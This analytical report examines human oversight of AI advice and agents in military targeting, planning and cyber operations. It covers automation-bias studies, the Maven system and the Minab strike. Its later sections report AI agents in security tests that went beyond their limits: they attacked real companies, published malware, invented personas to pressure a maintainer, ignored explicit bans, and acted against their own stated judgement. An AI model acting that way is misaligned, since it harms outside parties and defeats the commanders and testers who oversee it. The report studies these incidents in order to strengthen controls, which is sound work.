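Aversion to AI advice is not much of a safeguard if AI greatly increases the number of recommendations. In a separate theoretical argument, Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Commanders who approved 90 percent of the human process's targets would order 90 strikes a year, while those who approved only 10 percent of the AI system's targets would order more than 1,800.

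### Task, stakes and time pressure

People seem to rely on AI less when they can see the answer for themselves. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in Canberra tested vision AI, software that detects and labels objects on a screen, such as people or vehicles. Participants in their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without the labels. The labels had no significant effect in fairly simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they saw.

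The lack of a significant effect is some comfort to those who fear that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a device, a worry described in an article from the Australian Army Research Centre. It is equally disappointing for anyone who hoped that labels would improve decisions. But it does not prove that labels have no effect, and a label reading "person" adds little when a person is plainly visible. Such a label also doesn't recommend what to do, whereas a planning aid often does.

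In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often. This is reasonable, because good advice is most useful to people who can't work out the answer alone, but those people are also the least able to notice when the advice is wrong.

The stakes may explain much of the difference between the Israeli results and the others. Survey respondents faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. The Israeli personnel also considered hypothetical strikes, but theirs involved civilian casualties, and they could avoid responsibility for those deaths and injuries by refusing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An officer who was already uneasy about a strike might well treat the AI source as a good reason to refuse. The same officer might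 readily accept the system's advice if it recommended calling off the strike.

A planning staff may have the opposite incentive. Rejecting an AI-drafted plan the night before it is due means writing another, while accepting it requires only a signature. If people prefer the choice that demands less of them, they would tend to refuse strikes and accept drafted plans. None of these experiments tests this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that planners will be as sceptical as the Israeli personnel were.

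The effect of time pressure is less clear. Reports of wartime approvals within seconds suggest that hurried people accept whatever the machine recommends, but the Vincennes crew had very little time and acted against correct data. The aircraft survey can't isolate the effect of time pressure because its harder rounds varied both the viewing time and how much of the aircraft was visible. Stress may strengthen whatever the person already expects. If so, a crew that expects an attack would reject reassuring output, and a staff that expects its aid to be right would skip the check.

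The experiments were also short, with half the cadets finishing within 12 minutes. During the test rounds they got no feedback, and the advice was wrong about half the time. They therefore could not get used to a system that is nearly always right, which is when Bainbridge expected attention to fade. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found significantly more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even if the rate of automation bias is low in a short experiment, it could be much higher after six months with a good planning aid.

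### Blaming the wrong adviser

Feedback may not correct these errors over time, because people can learn the wrong lesson from it. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval game in which 26 video-game players, none recruited as soldiers, each commanded a carrier group. One AI adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many should attack. Each participant played six games of up to seven minutes, making a decision every minute and receiving a score at the end of each game.

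Neither adviser was perfect. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and all together. The timing of attacks had much less effect on the score. Yet after a bad game many players kept the same defence and delayed their attacks, while after a good game they were more likely to keep the attack timing the same. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often failed to work out which decisions had caused the loss, and corrected the wrong adviser's part of the plan.

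The evidence for this is suggestive. No group received immediate feedback, so the experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistake. A running score also gave players some information during each game. Parakh and Feigh infer blame from what players did next, but a player who holds back an attack after a heavy defeat may just be more cautious, without blaming the attack adviser.

The researchers also used fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by game scores would have had reason to trust the worse ones.

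Planning staffs can easily make the same mistake. If no intruder tries to enter the port during the ten days, the team's plan will look like a success despite the open connection to the cranes. If an intruder gets in, the team may blame the agent that played the intruder for failing to predict the attack, even though the error came from the agent that listed the assumptions using an outdated diagram. Keeping each agent's output separately would let the team find the error later. Reviewing those outputs before anyone knows how the operation went would be even better, because the result couldn't sway the reviewers.

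### From identifying an aircraft to reviewing a plan

Some parts of plan review resemble the aircraft task. For example, an aid may say, correctly or not, that nothing outside the port connects to the crane network, and the planner can check whether that is true. The cadets' results are a reasonable starting point for individual claims like this. They suggest that people who can check an answer and take the task seriously will usually resist bad advice.

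Even a reviewer who accepts few errors can leave at least one in a document. The average brief in MA-Bench contained about five false statements and wrong moves. If a reviewer had an 8 percent chance of accepting each of five such errors, roughly the cadets' rate, at least one would remain in 34 percent of briefs (1 − 0.92⁵). At 18 percent, the public's rate, the share rises to 63 percent. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and as easy to check as an aircraft's tail, so the true figures for planning could be much higher.

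The experiment also required participants to answer before they saw the advice, a safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues recommend but planners often lack. A planner who starts from the aid's draft has no first answer to defend and may never form one. Automation bias is therefore probably more common among staffs that let the aid write first than it was among the cadets. Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same flawed draft to two groups of planners, only one of which had written its own mission analysis.

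Planners can also accept only part of a recommendation. For example, a staff might keep the aid's task list, change its timetable and discard its preferred course of action. Researchers would have to score each change separately, because a single figure for whether the staff "followed" the plan would mean very little. They would also need experts to judge questions such as whether a delay to loading is worth the extra security, but the planners who graded items for MA-Bench often disagreed.

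Omissions are the hardest errors to study this way. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It could not record cases where a person failed to act because the system gave no warning, since participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. Yet omissions made up most of the failures in MA-Bench, and the port team's missing hospital was one of them. An experiment for planners would therefore need planted omissions as well as planted errors.

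## Wartime and headquarters use of the Maven system

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how staffs use AI advice outside experiments, when the strikes are real. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and targeting. One of the places they hit was a primary school in Minab, where about 120 children died. Nearly all the public evidence about Maven concerns targeting, in which staff decide what to strike and with which weapon. Planning a whole mission is a different task, but it also depends on people checking information that software gives them.

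### What Maven does and where people approve

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military units, which were collecting far more drone video than their analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System is one of its products. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

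The system shows intelligence from many sources on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. For a chosen target, the system ranks the available aircraft and other weapons. The operator can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike from the same screen.

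These steps don't require generative AI. Maven's language models run in separate tools. Threads works with documents that users upload, Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools, and Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has described language models helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. This use is the closest to planning, but the public evidence for it is limited. CSIS relied largely on interviews, unpublished Palantir documents and company demonstrations. During the Iran war, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude.

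People give approval at two or more points in the Maven process. In the Army's version, analysts validate the labels, and a request to strike then goes to the chain of command, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Global Security Review reports that Army doctrine makes the commander the final approval authority. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs (*Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies*, 2026).

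By these accounts, Maven has a person in the loop. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction matters legally, but the person's approval is a weak safeguard if the system has given the commander false information about the target.

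### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that was supported by more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is the best-known measure of Maven's value.

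The evidence for the well-known comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is limited. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed people involved in the project and watched one interim exercise. The paper is about how the Army developed the system, so it omits operational details, and it does not explain how performance was measured. The two numbers may also count different groups. The 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the Iraq cell, while the 20 exclude the developers from at least 21 companies who were improving the software. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, so participants did not have to check whether a building in a foreign town had become a school.

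Later writers have made the claim stronger. CSET says 20 people did work that had required 2,000, without mentioning that the 20 were in an exercise and the 2,000 in a war. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the comparison they cite is of staff numbers.

Oversight worked in one case during the exercises, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and developers quickly improved it. The soldiers could see from an image that a label was wrong, and the developers were close by, but both conditions are harder to meet in a war.

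Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision if one person could make it alone, and 36 seconds if two people had to review it. That may be enough time to reject a misread shadow in a photograph, but it is not enough to find out who uses a building.

### The strike on the school at Minab

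The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the building had belonged to the base before it became a school more than ten years earlier, and a fence separated the two. On the morning of the attack, teachers were sending pupils home because bombs had begun to fall on Tehran. The monitoring group Airwars later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

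The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Investigators had preliminarily concluded by March that the United States was responsible, and Central Command received a report in April. It kept the report for further examination because, a US official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers. After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

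The delay matters for oversight as well as for the families. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what service members had told investigators, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By early July, the military also hadn't ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. The US official said that the independent inquiry replaced it, but another source said that both could have happened at the same time.

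The report is still secret, so public accounts of what went wrong come mostly from anonymous officials. Some of them may have reason to shift blame to another office or the software.

### What each account would mean for oversight

A US official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared targets did not know. If that is the main cause, reading the target file more carefully would not have saved the school, because the file was wrong. The reviewer needed information from outside the file, such as the school's own website, which Air Force Times notes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with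 old ones. The port team's outdated network diagram poses the same problem.

CNN's sources gave a more troubling account. They said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date, and had done so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the system caught the old data and people with the authority to override it did so. Adding more warnings would achieve little. It might help to block expired entries until someone has rechecked them or a named commander has signed for the exception. A commander in a hurry could still sign, but would have to do so deliberately.

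These two accounts can both be true only if the right people did not see the warnings, or saw so many that they stopped paying attention. Reviewers who had seen a warning about the Minab file would have had a reason to doubt the file. The inquiry should therefore establish who saw each warning, because a warning that never reached the reviewer needs a different remedy from one that a superior dismissed.

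Staffing is a third explanation. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts under Hegseth had stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Colleagues already knew that the lists were out of date. If this contributed, the oversight that failed should have happened long before the target reached a commander. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike broke the laws of war and should not be reduced to a "blameless mistake". The duty to verify targets makes it difficult to defend relying on old records that staff have been warned about.

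Another concern is over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review found that reliance on Maven had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and reduced staffing. Its headline is stronger than this finding. Erfan (2026) acknowledges in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article, that the claim comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

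A recommendation based on a false record would show that the software passed on an error, not that it malfunctioned. To establish over-reliance, investigators would have to find that people skipped a check because they had Maven, and that the check would probably have revealed the school. Over-reliance is plausible if staff once spent hours comparing images and no longer did. But people have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed faulty maps and outdated databases.

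Operational reports can't show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, and outsiders don't know how many of those targets were wrong. There is also no comparison group, because no similar staff worked through the same list without the software. Even a complete count of errors wouldn't show whether they were caused by Maven, the pace of the campaign or the age of the data.

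*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems used in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This is compatible with all the accounts that start from bad data or ignored warnings. However, it does not show that the systems were well designed, because software can work as programmed and still display a years-old record the same way as one from yesterday. If Maven did this, part of the remedy would be to change its design.

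Claude's role is even less clear. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It also reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. EconoTimes reported in October that AI's part in the strike was still unresolved, so Minab is not an established case of generative AI failing.

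### Whether checking can keep up

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where the witnesses included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

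They argue that software can propose targets much faster than it used to, but confirming what a building is used for takes about as long as before, so each target gets less attention unless the military adds reviewers. The Iran figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is suggestive. It doesn't show how long anyone had to check a target, however, because many people worked at once and some of the preparation came before the war.

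Supporters of Maven reply that it gives people more time to think. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, said that before such tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that a lot of information went unused because there were too few analysts.

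A simple calculation shows that both sides can be right. If a staff has H hours and gathering data takes g hours per target, the staff can spend H/n − g hours analysing each of n targets. Suppose the staff has 100 hours, Cukor's percentages describe its work on 100 targets, and software then makes gathering ten times faster.

| | Targets | Hours gathering data | Hours analysing | Analysis per target |
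|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 97 | 3 | 1.8 minutes |
| With the software | 100 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 54 minutes |
| With the software | 500 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 6.2 minutes |
| With the software | 1,000 | 97 | 3 | 11 seconds |

The staff can handle nearly 790 targets before each one gets less analysis than it used to. Faster gathering helps oversight up to that number, but oversight gets worse once the commander asks for more. The calculation relies on percentages that are Cukor's impression and on an illustrative tenfold gain, but it shows that the number of targets the commander asks for matters as much as the software's speed.

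Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another of the commission's witnesses, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If so, they are using most of the time saved to find more targets. He also thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Faster strikes may justify somewhat less checking if they shorten a war, but Iran was still attacking US forces nearly nine months after the first strikes.

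Targeting experts hope that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Such a check might have revealed the school at Minab. It would also produce false alarms, and commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data could bypass its warnings too.

Testing the software alone would not reveal that problem. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that current model tests provide little evidence about how systems behave under time pressure in a hierarchy, or about how people rely on them under stress. A useful test would include the whole staff, working under a senior officer who presses them for quick answers.

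### NATO's headquarters and the move into planning

According to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven had reached full operational capability after extensive testing across Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Headquarters had used the system in exercises to follow events and support decisions, with about 550 people working on it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre.

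Full operational capability means that NATO considers the system ready for its intended use. It does not measure how often the system is right or how often staff notice when it is wrong, and the number of users shows only the exercise's size. Exercises like these could provide evidence the wartime reports lack, because the organisers know the correct answers, nobody gets hurt, and they can run the same problem with and without the software. They could enter an outdated record with a visible warning, then count how many staff notice it and how many commanders approve it without checking when the schedule is tight.

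This would be especially useful before Maven-like systems take on more planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using them to plan ammunition resupply for artillery units and each day's air missions, which now take 72 hours to plan. They expect both processes to become faster and need fewer people without any loss of human judgement. These uses are still proposals, and the case for them rests partly on the comparison of 20 people with 2,000.

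A shorter air-planning cycle could improve oversight because a plan written the day before a mission can use newer information than one written three days before. It also leaves less time to question the plan. Whether oversight improves depends largely on the data, much of which, according to CSET, is now in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The CSET report's first recommendation is to make this data available to the software. Before that happens, each unit should record who last checked each file and when. Planners who find an old spreadsheet on a colleague's computer can ask about it, but they may not know it exists if they only see its contents on a shared map.

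## Oversight of AI agents in cyber operations

Maven recommends targets, and a person then orders the strike. But some of the agents that US cyber forces now use search military networks on their own, so the person who approves their task does not approve each step. In 2026, AI developers and a British government institute found that agents in cybersecurity tests had gone beyond the tests and acted against real organisations. This evidence is about carrying out operations rather than planning them, but it matters for planning because a commander who approves a plan has less control over the operation if the agent carrying it out can depart from the plan.

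### How US cyber forces divide work with agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents. The task force has about ten members, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force*, and trains an agent for each job in a cyber unit, such as data engineer or host analyst (who checks individual computers for signs of intrusion). By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and other agents that played the attacker.

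In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says each agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier does. The agent trains for its role, goes on a mission "with a human watching" and delivers its results. When it makes a mistake, people teach it the correct way to do the task and it retrains.

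Eubank said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent accepts risk on its own behalf. A commander accepts risk by letting an operation go ahead despite a known danger, so Eubank's statement is about authority. An agent's actions can still carry risks that nobody has accepted. For example, an agent scanning the port's network for intruders could crash an old crane controller when nobody had considered that possibility.

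He also described people as "in and on the loop", without specifying which tasks need a person's approval and which only need monitoring. The difference matters because agents act much faster than the people watching them, as he acknowledged.

The qualification record is also limited because it shows only that a soldier has a skill. The unit can usually assume that a soldier won't break into a stranger's computer to complete an exercise, but the 2026 tests show that it can't assume this of an agent. Retraining also changes an agent, so the agent should qualify again before its next mission.

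All this comes from commanders' statements. The public accounts include how long the task force took to build its first agents (about 45 days), but not how many intrusions the agents find, how many false alarms they raise or how often people correct them. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the Army's own article on a related tool, similarly quotes an officer's claim that the tool "empowers one analyst to act as many" but has no measurements. The tool, NimbusAI, sorts network data and identifies threats, while soldiers assess each threat and choose the response.

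The command already has agents that play the attacker, so it could measure its defending agents' performance fairly easily. The attacking agents could plant simulated intrusions, and the command could compare the share found by the defending agents with the share found by human teams. The attacking and defending agents should run on different models, because agents that share a model may overlook the same attack routes.

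US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations, has ruled out full autonomy. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command was testing different levels of human oversight. Novotny said that existing military rules cover the danger to civilian systems. He said staff know about hospitals and schools before they train a model, and then make sure it does what they told it to do.

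That is the right order of work, but it succeeds only if the staff's records identify the hospitals, and the port team's inventory did not. Staff would also have to repeat the testing for each model, and Novotny wanted operators to be able to switch freely between models, including Chinese ones.

The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* reports that Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. The increase shows how much the command wants agents, but it is not evidence that they work well. One official said that everyone in the command was doing "their own 'home brew' thing". With projects so scattered, a unit whose agent oversteps its limits may have no easy way to warn the others.

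Sutton (2026) told Congress in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* that AI would let the military automate lower-risk cyber work and move people to more specialised tasks. This is sensible if commanders judge risk by what an agent can reach as well as by what they have asked it to do. The test incidents began in settings that looked safe because everything in them was meant to be fictional.

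### Anthropic's four cases

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

The human errors were much the same each time. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompts said the models had none, but the connection was open. Nobody checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

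The models' conduct differed. The last column of the table is an inference from Anthropic's accounts.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | Where a person could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth | When it tried to abort, if it had been able to alert someone |
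| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise | Before the test, by checking the name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | Before publication, by requiring approval |
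| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Misread the signs at first, but later recognised the target as real and stopped | When it began to scan outside the exercise |

No person stopped them. Anthropic discovered the cases weeks or months later, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that defence and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believed that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Both conclusions are plausible, since the open connection made the harm possible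 and the models' conduct caused it. The July explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and its revision is a warning to investigators about relying on such statements.

Anthropic restarted the models partway through and changed what they saw to test how they would have responded to other evidence. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, so a clear statement of limits might have prevented that case. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

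In one of these experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the run without the history, and were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the case, because the reasoning was persuasive. Reviewers, whether human or model, should therefore check what the agent is about to do, and to which system, before they read its explanation.

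Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and says the filters on its public models would have blocked the three main cases. This offers little reassurance to a military cyber unit, because an offensive team, or one that plays the attacker in exercises, gives such instructions and would probably need to switch the filters off.

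Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, which CNN reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The OpenAI case that prompted Anthropic's review differed because the test environment was isolated. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

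### The British test and its replays

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with the model developers' filters switched off. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

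AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. This error can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

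In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, a human, refused. This is one of the clearest successes of human oversight in any of these incidents, but conditions were favourable. The code could not enter the project without approval, the maintainer had only one change to examine, and refusing it had no downside. Oversight is harder for a commander who must approve an agent's plan by a deadline.

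The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when an alert about unusual network traffic revealed it. AISI then ended every run within an hour. A unit that promises to keep a person on the loop should therefore state how that person would find out about a problem, as well as how they would shut the agent down.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. Approving each agent's plan separately would not cover what the agents might do with each other's work, which is a reasonable concern for a command with 17 groups of agents.

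Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case at AISI with simulated tools, so that no real person could be affected. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task without being asked, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

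They then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. The ban worked far better than the evidence did, but a commander could hardly accept that failure rate. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. It might be lower if the ban were in the original instructions, where such limits normally appear.

A back briefing is a weaker check on agents than on people because an agent's actions can contradict its answers. An officer who explains that the hospital is off limits will very probably leave it alone. In the replays, however, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Questioning an agent about its plan can still reveal a misunderstanding, but a good answer is weak evidence of what the agent will do ten hours later.

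The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six did so in 8 percent or less, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

The low rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the rules, so a more skilful version might not have stopped. Newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, and AISI can't tell how much of their improvement depends on that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

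### Skill no longer limits delegation as it did

Until recently, a unit could rely partly on its agents' lack of skill, because an agent that got stuck halfway through a simple network could not go far beyond its instructions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, AISI had a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised this network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had also used in the July test, never succeeded.

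Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable, since AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

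Even so, the December result changes what a planner can assume, because the models found routes that the network's builders had not put there. A commander who lets such an agent choose its own route can approve the objective and the limits, but can't review a route that nobody has found yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". An agent may also reach the objective without staying within the limits, so a unit should test both before it delegates more.

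Defenders have to plan for attackers with similar tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. An attack that takes five hours still leaves time for a watch officer to approve a disconnection, if somebody notices the intruder early. The argument for letting defensive agents act without approval is stronger for small, reversible steps, such as isolating one office computer.

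### Approving the plan, the action or the access

In the Locked Shields comparison, the agents only wrote plans, so the experts could read everything that mattered. When an agent also carries out the plan, people can control it in three main ways.

| What people control | What this can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Wrong aims, unclear limits and false assumptions | Anything the agent does outside the plan |
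| Important actions | A harmful step that the reviewer recognises | Harm from a step that looks routine |
| The agent's access | Contact with systems outside a fixed boundary | Harm inside the boundary, or escape through an unknown flaw |

Suppose the commander approves a search of "the port's networks and their connections", and the port team has an agent hunt for intruders on the business network. The agent finds the contractor's remote connection to the cranes, which the team needed to know about, but then follows it into the contractor's own network, where the team has no permission to be. The wording of the approval covers this action, although the commander never meant to allow it.

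Approving a plan is useful here mainly because it makes people decide where the boundary is. None of Anthropic's prompts defined that boundary, and the company thought clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. A supervisor can also compare the agent's behaviour with the plan. But the plan doesn't ensure that the agent stays within the boundary, as the three samples that ignored the ban show.

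Some officers would point out that it is often right to change methods when the situation changes. Commanders expect this of good subordinates, and an agent that follows an outdated plan to the letter could also do harm. But commanders can give subordinates this freedom because they share an understanding of what nobody should do to complete the task, and the test agents did not reliably act on such an understanding. The plan could therefore let the agent choose how it searches but fix which systems it may touch. It should also give the agent a way to stop and call a person, which might have prevented the case of the early Opus 4.6.

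Approving every action would give people the most control only in theory. If the port team's agent takes 1,000 steps and each approval takes 30 seconds, the reviewer would work for more than eight hours and be too tired to read the later steps properly. If the team instead requires approval only when the agent contacts an outside system, changes a setting or uses a new password, and 20 steps qualify, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each, finish in an hour and 40 minutes, and telephone the port operator when in doubt.

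An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should select those 20 steps. Opus 4.7 would probably not have asked permission to leave the exercise, because it treated the real company as part of it. A program that compared each address with an approved list would have stopped Opus 4.7 regardless of its reasoning.

Limits on access are the strongest protection against the kind of departure in Anthropic's cases because they don't depend on the agent's judgement or a reviewer's attention. They still need testing, because Anthropic wrongly thought its exercises were isolated, and OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was isolated. A unit should have someone try to reach the internet from the agent's machine before each operation, and have a separate monitor raise an alarm if anything gets out.

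Offensive operations can't use isolation in the same way, because the agent has to enter someone else's network. The team can restrict it to approved addresses, but a military server and a clinic may share an address. Restrictions also make agents less useful. A tight boundary at the port would have kept the agent out of the contractor's network, and the team would have had to ask the contractor to search it, which could have taken days.

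A boundary also doesn't protect people who depend on systems inside it. The port's data line belongs to the port, so an agent with permission to isolate the network could cut the line while staying within its limits. If the agent had to ask first, the watch officer would see a request to cut off an intruder's access to the port and would probably approve it. The hospital would lose its records in either case, unless someone had found its connection to the line during planning.
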